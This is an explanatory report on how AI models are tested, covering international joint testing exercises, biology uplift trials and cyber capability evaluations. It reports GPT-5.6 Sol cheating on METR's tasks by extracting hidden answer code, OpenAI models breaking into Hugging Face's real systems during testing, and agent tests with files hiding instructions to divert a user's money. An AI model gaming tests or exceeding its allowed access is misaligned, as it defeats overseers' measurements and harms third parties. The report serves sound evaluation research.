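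The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has run a series of exercises that are the closest AI testers have come to a ring trial. The network dates from 2024 and was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

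*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes joint tests of Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in October and November 2024. They first used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the United States'. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

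The American and British teams had reported margins of error of 0.5 and 0.6 points, but these margins do not account for mistakes in a laboratory's code. Singapore's original error was several times as large as either margin, and it was discovered only because other teams had tested the same model.

The institutes also tried SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. This time each institute chose its own prompts, to see how much the choice mattered. The UK gave basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The US told the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. These scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins of 0.3 and 0.4 that the American and British teams reported for their own results.

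Three laboratories are too few to measure precisely how much scores vary between laboratories. If the three institutes were a random sample of laboratories whose scores followed a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 2.5 to 30 points. With eight laboratories and the same observed spread, it would run from about 3 to 10 points.

None of these tests concerned a dangerous ability, and the institutes chose them mainly to practise working together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a second exercise that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

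The third exercise moved on to testing agents. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of private information and the other on cybersecurity. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results of both in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, all the network's members except the United States.

In the first part, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The larger agent behaved acceptably on 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one on 14 to 35 per cent. These figures partly reflect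 skill, because an agent could also fail an innocent task by using its tools clumsily.

Two other AI models scored the same transcripts as the human reviewers. One disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details. The humans counted this as a failure, while some of the AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so no single correction would make their scores match the humans' scores.

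*FUSE* found a similar problem in chemistry and biology. Three human experts agreed closely, with intraclass correlations of 0.91 for how well models resisted pressure to help and 0.85 for how usable their harmful answers were (1 is perfect agreement). An AI judge put the responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on the two 100-point scales. Such a judge can help rank models, but its scores could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold that a developer had set using expert scores.

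Singapore ran all the main tests in this first part, so the institutes did not measure how much the results depend on where the tests are run. The other institutes mostly helped with translation and scored the transcripts. Each combination of agent and language got only one run.

The cybersecurity part came closer to a ring trial. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two downloadable models on exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They used 40 professional-level exercises from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They first ran a common baseline, with ten attempts per exercise, and then each changed different settings.

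The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the success rate. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference. A higher *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, lowered the success rate of one model but not the other. Testing both models in the same laboratory at the same high temperature would therefore still bias the comparison against one of them.

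Results also varied a great deal between repeat runs. One model had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises, solving each on some attempts but not on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The exercise still does not provide a value for σ_L, because the main statistical analysis covered the model, benchmark, temperature, tools, instructions and length limit, but not which institute ran the test. The report appeared in January 2026, and there seems to have been no further joint exercise on dangerous capabilities that year.

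In late 2024, the British and American institutes also worked together to test two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, including for biological and cyber capabilities. Each institute ran different tests, which let them cover more in the short time available. Because the tests were different, they did not check whether either institute's results were reproducible.

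### How one scoring rule changed a result

Laboratories that run identical tests can report very different results if they disagree about one scoring rule. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time.

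GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
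| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's highest estimate is more than twenty times its lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. The estimates differ because they use different rules for scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

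The rule for scoring cheating can also change how models compare. Under the usual rule, according to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A laboratory that counted cheating as success would have put it far ahead, at least until it rescored the other models the same way. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts also affects how often a model cheats, so laboratories using the same rule could still get different results.

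METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests mostly on evidence from outside the test.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

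Other laboratories can repeat a test only if they know what was in it. But published questions can leak into training data, and detailed questions and answers about weapons could help an attacker.

Thresholds and scoring rules still work after they are published. A developer might aim to land just below a published threshold, but if the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot check the decision at all. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that companies often rely on internal tests, so others can't easily verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. They propose common minimum thresholds and a shared procedure for measuring them. Without common thresholds, even identical test results might lead to different decisions. In the versions of the companies' safety frameworks they compared, OpenAI defined its High level in cybersecurity by what a model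 can do, while Google defined its level by the additional harm expected.

The United States has gone further towards secrecy. In August 2026, the White House and leading AI companies agreed a voluntary framework under which the companies can submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. The public does not know the thresholds or exactly which models it covers. A presidential order in June had already allowed officials to classify the benchmarking process and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered".

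A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two terms that reportedly determine which models qualify. If so, two reviewers inside the government could reach different decisions about the same model. Safety advocates and sceptics of regulation both objected, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*. The Center for AI Safety reports that a conservative think tank filed a freedom-of-information request for the text. Officials may worry that publishing the criteria would show foreign governments which abilities the agency takes most seriously.

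Several laboratories with security clearance could test the same models. Without releasing any test questions, the government could then publish an outline of the protocol, the number of laboratories, and how much results varied between laboratories (σ_L) and within each one (σ_r). Readers would then know how much to trust a classified result, even if they could not repeat the test.

Independent testers also work under restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions in response. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Seah and colleagues identify the models in the third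 joint exercise only by letters, so an outside laboratory cannot repeat the tests on the same models.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical approach that may ease part of the conflict by testing a model without showing the questions to its developer or the model's weights to the tester. Both sides upload their material to a secure enclave, a computing environment whose hardware encrypts everything in memory. Before uploading, each side checks a signed digital fingerprint of the software inside. The enclave runs the test, releases aggregate scores and shuts down.

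Google tried this on one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using private questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons and from Singapore's institute. The questions were about harmful content rather than dangerous capabilities. The two sides no longer have to rely on a developer's promise not to keep the questions, but they still have to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider not to work together against them.

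The fingerprint would also help with replication, because a second laboratory could confirm that it was running exactly the same software, but any mistake in the code would be repeated too. The institutes found the cause of Singapore's low mathematics score by reading transcripts, and they could not have found it from aggregate scores alone. An enclave for dangerous-capability tests would need to let an agreed reviewer inspect the transcripts.

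### Which validation modules AI tests meet

AI testers have made the most progress on test definition. Public benchmarks such as Cybench come with tasks and code that anyone can run, and the network has begun to agree on common methods. CAISI (2026), the American institute, describes a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations after a December 2025 meeting and mentions its own draft guidance. The network then published a best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). Companies' internal tests remain undefined to outsiders, who cannot see the full protocols.

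Variability within a laboratory is easy to measure by repeating a test. The testers in the cybersecurity exercise ran each task ten times, which measured it for that model and set-up. The tests of fraud and leaks used a single run, which cannot measure variability, so they do not meet this module's requirement.

The mathematics exercise is encouraging evidence of transferability. Three institutes' scores ended up within 1.6 points of each other, but only after the institutes had shared code and corrected a mistake, and the test was far simpler than an agent task or an expert red-team exercise. The standard for between-laboratory variability requires several laboratories to run the same protocol independently and publish the spread of their results, and no dangerous-capability test has clearly met it.

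Researchers could organise such a trial now. Downloadable models would suit it because every laboratory can test the same file, whereas a company can change a model on its own servers. The organisers could hide the models' names, as toxicologists do with coded chemicals. They could also include versions with a hidden ability that they know about, and count how many laboratories find it. Those versions could later become reference items for performance standards, which AI testers also lack.

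Predictive capacity and applicability domain remain largely unmet, and a ring trial cannot supply them, however many laboratories take part.

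## From test scores to laboratory work in biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical questions from their own specialities. That summer, 153 beginners attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory, about half of them with the help of o3 and similar models. Those with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without. Together, the two results are the most direct public check so far on whether a model's high biology score means it can help people do more in the laboratory.

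### What the question sets showed

The virologists took the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio built with support from the AI developers' association. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the test has 322 questions about solving problems in virus research, with photographs and microscope images. Only safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions, so they are less likely to leak into training data.

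*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a later study that gave the test to beginners, describes the test's strict scoring. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone guessing at random has at most a 1 in 16 chance of getting a question right. Experts averaged only 22 per cent, although they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI or colleagues.

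Once models could beat experts like these, developers could no longer point to low scores as a sign of safety. But, as METR notes, it remained unclear how much a high-scoring model would help a beginner. A beginner may not realise that anything is wrong or know which details to mention, whereas an expert who writes a test question has already noticed what went wrong, described it in the right technical terms and supplied the relevant picture.

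### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a research non-profit. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours.

Four in five participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. They were probably more able than most beginners, since the 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, against a population average of 100.

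An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The AI group could then use any model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so these filters could not explain a poor result. The organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet-only group. Neither group could use email or messaging to ask an expert for help.

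The participants had five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA into a given sequence, and using cells to produce a virus. The fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Together the tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked.

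The participants knew whether they had AI, but the people judging their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code numbers and mixed those from the two groups before handing them over. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began.

This is evidently the study that the Frontier Model Forum had announced with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The design matches the one announced, and Hong and colleagues name both organisations among their funders. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design.

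### What happened in the laboratory

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarises the completion rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

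The last row represents 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Growing cells came closest, with a gap in AI's favour that would be this large about 6 per cent of the time if AI made no difference.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent of the AI group grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5 per cent of the internet group. The difference was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which weakens the evidence. Still, the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts, so AI probably did help with this task.

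More people produced the virus in the AI group (14) than in the internet group (9), but fewer completed all three core tasks (4 compared with 5). DNA assembly was the only task on which the AI group did worse.

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into steps to see how far people got before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 steps in its own summary.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at every step of a task and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A statistical model based on each person's furthest step put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

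Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a model that accounted for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore modestly reduce the success rate or substantially increase it, though it probably would not quadruple it. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished.

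A ratio like this also depends on the difficulty of the task. On the warm-up, 78 per cent of those without AI succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. On a task that almost no beginner can do alone, the ratio could be much larger even if few people with AI succeeded.

### What the trial could have detected

Hong and colleagues had expected more people to succeed. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a survey, biology experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, predicted 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. DNA assembly accounts for much of the error. Based on the pilot simulations, the researchers expected 58.5 per cent of people to succeed at it without AI, but only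 18 per cent did.

With so few successes, only a very large difference would have shown up. A standard approximation gives the number of people *n* that a trial needs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. If *p*₁ is 6.6 per cent and *n* is 76, *p*₂ has to be about 20 per cent, three times the internet group's rate. With the exact test that Hong and colleagues used, it has to be closer to 22 per cent. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

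Even if AI had doubled the success rate, the trial would therefore probably have missed the effect, so its failure to find a significant difference is not evidence that AI had no effect. According to the same formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent reliably.

The trial leaves the relative benefit of AI very uncertain, but it shows fairly clearly that most beginners of this kind could not do the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without mid-2025 models. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed them. This gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent for the true success rate, far below the forecast of 27 per cent.

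The results for single tasks are easier to interpret because success was more common. If 50 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial of the same size can reliably detect a rise to about 70 per cent, which is 1.4 times as high rather than three times. Future trials could detect smaller effects with the same number of people by making intermediate steps a main outcome. However, these steps are further from the harm people worry about, because completing only some of them does not produce a virus.

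### The same kind of help at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when beginners only had to answer questions, write code or design something on a computer. They gave 57 people tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The share of correct answers rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly 3.4. The paper describes people using AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the increase in odds.

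On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, while experts averaged 22.2 per cent. Beginners with AI also outscored the experts on a test about human pathogens, with 41 per cent against 31 per cent. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, with 32.5 per cent against 25.3 per cent.

Ten people without a science background did these written tests, using AI for some tasks and the internet for others. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes differences in ability between groups, but ten people is a small sample to generalise from. The other 47 participants had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task. Some participants had tested language models before, so they may have been better at using AI than the average beginner.

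AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people with it scored 53 per cent and people without it scored 58. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper and suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because no one had to find the right source. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

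Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI had little difficulty with the models' safeguards. The figure is the share who gave no sign of difficulty in what they wrote. Some may never have had a question refused, because models don't necessarily treat test questions as dangerous.

### Smaller trials and trials with experts

Before 2026, laboratory trials were tiny or short. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a test protein, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results suggested a benefit from AI, but with ten people that could easily be chance, so the pilot was more useful as practice in running such a study than as evidence of a benefit.

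The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models with web search and coding tools could produce workable DNA designs and laboratory protocols. This is stronger evidence than an exam score, because all the steps of a protocol have to work together. But an expert may be able to follow a protocol that a beginner cannot. The institute has also done hands-on work, which Hong and colleagues list among studies that had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

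Anthropic has mostly tested written plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 found that the models notably helped beginners plan how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They add that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, such as 8 to 10 people.

Anthropic has also run trials with biologists who have doctorates. In 2025, those who used Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a written virus-reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In 2026, experts with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those without it. Yet the assessors did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

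An earlier OpenAI trial, published in 2024, is one of the few to compare experts with less experienced people. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about creating biological threats, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

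| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory work over eight weeks | AI and internet v. internet | 5.2% v. 6.6% completed the core tasks | Mid-2025 |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 beginners | Getting bacteria to make a protein | AI v. internet | No clear difference | 2025 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Questions, coding and design | AI and internet v. internet | About 17% v. 5% correct | Mostly first half of 2025 |
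| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written answers about threats | AI and internet v. internet | Small gains, not significant | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | Written virus reconstruction | AI v. internet | 1.97 times as good | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) |
| Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | Written plans | AI v. internet | 0.64 v. 0.37 | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) |

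The clear gains in the table all come from work on paper or on a computer. This suggests that AI helps with planning but not with hands-on work, though it does not quite establish it, because the people and the models also differed. The laboratory trials used beginners and models from 2025 or earlier, while the most recent trials used experts and newer models. Comparing any two rows therefore cannot show whether the kind of work, the people or the models matter most.

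### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

A written test involves no manual work. In the laboratory, people have to keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which are skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show what the hands are doing. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on this kind of skill, so manual skill can be only part of the explanation.

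A robot can take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. A human assistant told the model where the materials were, ran its programs and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The model did better in the laboratory than in a simulated version of the task, apparently because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, while in the simulation the model did not always check its own work.

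Here the computer-based test underestimated what the model could do in practice. The evidence is limited, because three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate of only about 29 per cent. The task was also a single, well-documented procedure, and the assistant had supplied the manufacturer's instructions. But the result shows that tests can underestimate laboratory results as well as overestimate them, and that the gap depends on how the work is divided between the person, the model and the equipment.

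Beginners also did not make full use of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone often did better than a beginner using several. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 per cent, nearly twice the score of beginners with AI. The clearest exception was a general exam of very hard questions, where beginners with AI beat even the best model, but a few participants had found the exam's questions online, so the exception may not be real.

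In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. Each person's total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging everyone to use the models more might not have been enough to improve results. But people who were struggling may have turned to AI more often, which would hide any benefit from using it.

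Wrong answers probably hindered participants most in the DNA task, where they needed the model to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials. Hong and colleagues found that it often got both wrong. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but did not get to the correct ones any sooner. Beginners had little choice but to try a suggested sequence that a trained biologist might have recognised as unworkable.

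People often cannot tell when they have a wrong answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who said they were completely certain were right only about 45 per cent of the time with AI and 35 per cent without. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Even so, those who deferred to the models more tended to score higher. Deferring makes sense on a test where the model's answers are usually better than the person's, but it works less well in a laboratory, where a mistake early in a long procedure can ruin everything that follows.

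Length matters because every step has to go right. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a task with *k* steps is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each *p* is the chance of getting through one step. As an invented example, take a task with ten steps, each with a 75 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing the whole task is 5.6 per cent. If AI raises every step to 80 per cent, the chance nearly doubles, to 10.7 per cent. But suppose that it helps with only nine steps and gives bad advice on the tenth, lowering that step to 40 per cent. Then the chance of finishing is 5.4 per cent, slightly less than without AI. A model can therefore help at almost every step and still not help anyone finish, which is roughly the pattern in the DNA task.

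More time may also have helped the internet group catch up. Someone with 156 hours can find good instructions without AI, so a model that mainly saves search time will make less difference than it would in an afternoon. This is consistent with the result of the design task, in which both groups already had the key paper. But on most other tasks in that study, people without AI hardly improved over time, so extra hours with a search engine do not always help.

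A better-designed trial could separate these explanations. The organisers could give beginners a written test with AI help, then have the same people do the laboratory work. If people who did well on the test failed in the laboratory, manual skill would be the likely obstacle. If they did badly on the test even though the model alone did well, the problem would be how they used it. Another group could follow instructions that an expert had obtained from the same model, which would show how much success depends on asking the right questions.

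### Two readings of the gap

On one reading, the question sets exaggerate the danger. Only a few beginners completed basic virology work in a well-equipped laboratory with help from a model that beats most virologists on written tests. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in important ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than usual. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

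That reading is sound for beginners using mid-2025 models, but the experts' questions in the Virology Capabilities Test may still be a good test of whether a model can advise an expert. If so, the mistake would be to treat the score as a measure of what a beginner can do.

The other reading is that trials with beginners understate the danger from people who already have some training. A biologist can ask a precise question, reject a bad suggestion and carry out a good one. Hong and colleagues think this may explain why AI has sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did not much help the participants in their own trial. Trials with experts also suggest this, but they covered only written work, where AI helps beginners too. No public trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

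A trained person also has less to gain on a standard task. If 80 per cent of graduate students can already complete it, AI can raise their success rate by at most a quarter, to 100 per cent. To see a larger effect, researchers would need a task that even experts find difficult, and such tasks matter most if the worry is a new kind of weapon. METR expects studies of such tasks to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit than beginners, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and research that could be misused needs closer supervision.

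Both readings could be right, since they concern different people. The laboratory trial offers some reassurance about beginners, at least for the models it covered. There is almost no laboratory evidence either way about capable graduate students, so a developer worried about them has to rely on written work. The overall risk depends as much on how many people of each kind might attempt an attack, which no uplift trial can measure.

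Even for beginners, the worst case could exceed what the trial found. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer of the sequence and protocol mistakes that were the models' main weakness in the DNA task. People are also getting used to AI, and someone who has used it daily for two years may get more out of the same model than someone with four hours of training.

### What trials cost and how late they arrive

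According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Researchers can rerun a question set cheaply on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants each time. But METR notes that models tend to outscore experts on a new question set within months, which limits how long the set is useful.

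METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full time for more than a year. They had to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people and run a laboratory for eight weeks. A second trial should be quicker because they have already solved many of these problems.

Developers, however, often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial this long can't inform the decision to release the model it tests unless the developer delays the release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

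METR therefore proposes running a large trial about every six months, separately from any model release. Developers would keep testing each new model with question sets and use the trials to check what the scores mean. Suppose the next trial found a gain of 15 percentage points with models that scored somewhat higher than those of 2025. Developers would then have reason to strengthen the safeguards on any model with a similar score, without waiting for a trial of that model. If scores had risen a great deal but laboratory success had not, developers could give the scores less weight.

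This would take time to become precise. A single trial gives one estimate of how much a group of models helps, and the first such estimate has a very wide interval. At two trials a year, collecting ten results would take five years, and both the models and the question sets would change in the meantime. Testing several models in one trial would be quicker, and METR says that adding a model is straightforward once the participants are there. But comparing the models with each other would require a separate group of participants for each model, which would make the trial much larger.

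The published record could also be biased toward reassuring results. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the study, it said an advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings and decide whether and when to release them. The board approved publication of a result that many people found reassuring, but it might reasonably have held back a trial in which AI helped beginners a great deal. Registering every trial in advance, as Hong and colleagues did with theirs, at least lets outsiders notice when a result is missing.

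METR's plan depends on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial shows that the model is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. METR thinks that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case, if misuse is unlikely. Because building good filters takes months, it recommends that companies develop and test stronger safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The plan does not work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot take it back, so the trial would have to come before the release.

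## From test scores to real computer intrusions

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's real systems. In computer security, real outcomes have followed test scores within months, whereas biologists have only one sizeable laboratory trial to compare with scores. The computer security scores broadly matched what the models could do, but gave little indication of how harm would come about.

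### Why cyber tests are quicker to check

A test of hacking skill can use the same programs that companies run, so an attack that works in the test will often work on the same version of the program elsewhere. A virology exam, by contrast, doesn't include the work with living cells that it is meant to predict. The success of an attack is also easy to check, because the attacker either gets the protected data or doesn't.

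Cyber tests are cheap to repeat. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten such attempts would cost about $850, less than a tenth of what the biology trial spent on each participant.

Real outcomes also become known quickly. A program's maintainers can often confirm a reported flaw within days by reproducing it. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in within a week, and OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports before the end of August. By contrast, the biology trial was published six months after its last session.

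Testers can copy software exactly, but it is much harder to copy the staff who watch a company's network or the way attackers choose targets. Even a good test score therefore has to be checked against real attacks.

### From single puzzles to a whole network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window and has since made its tests harder. It then moved to *capture-the-flag* puzzles, such as those in Cybench, where a model must find a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from almost none to more than ten years. It reports that models completed just over 10 per cent of the apprentice-level puzzles in early 2024 and about half by late 2025.

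No model could solve any expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time a year later.

The institute also estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, as METR does for coding. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80 per cent chance of completing a task that takes an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the tasks no longer measure how far ahead these models are or which is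 better.

A *cyber range* is a simulated network that an agent must attack in many steps. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to one part and must take over the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes this range and a second one, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

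A range tests whether an agent can combine skills that the puzzles test separately, and whether it can keep track of a plan for many hours. AISI has published these results for the 32-step attack. The third column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the number of successes.

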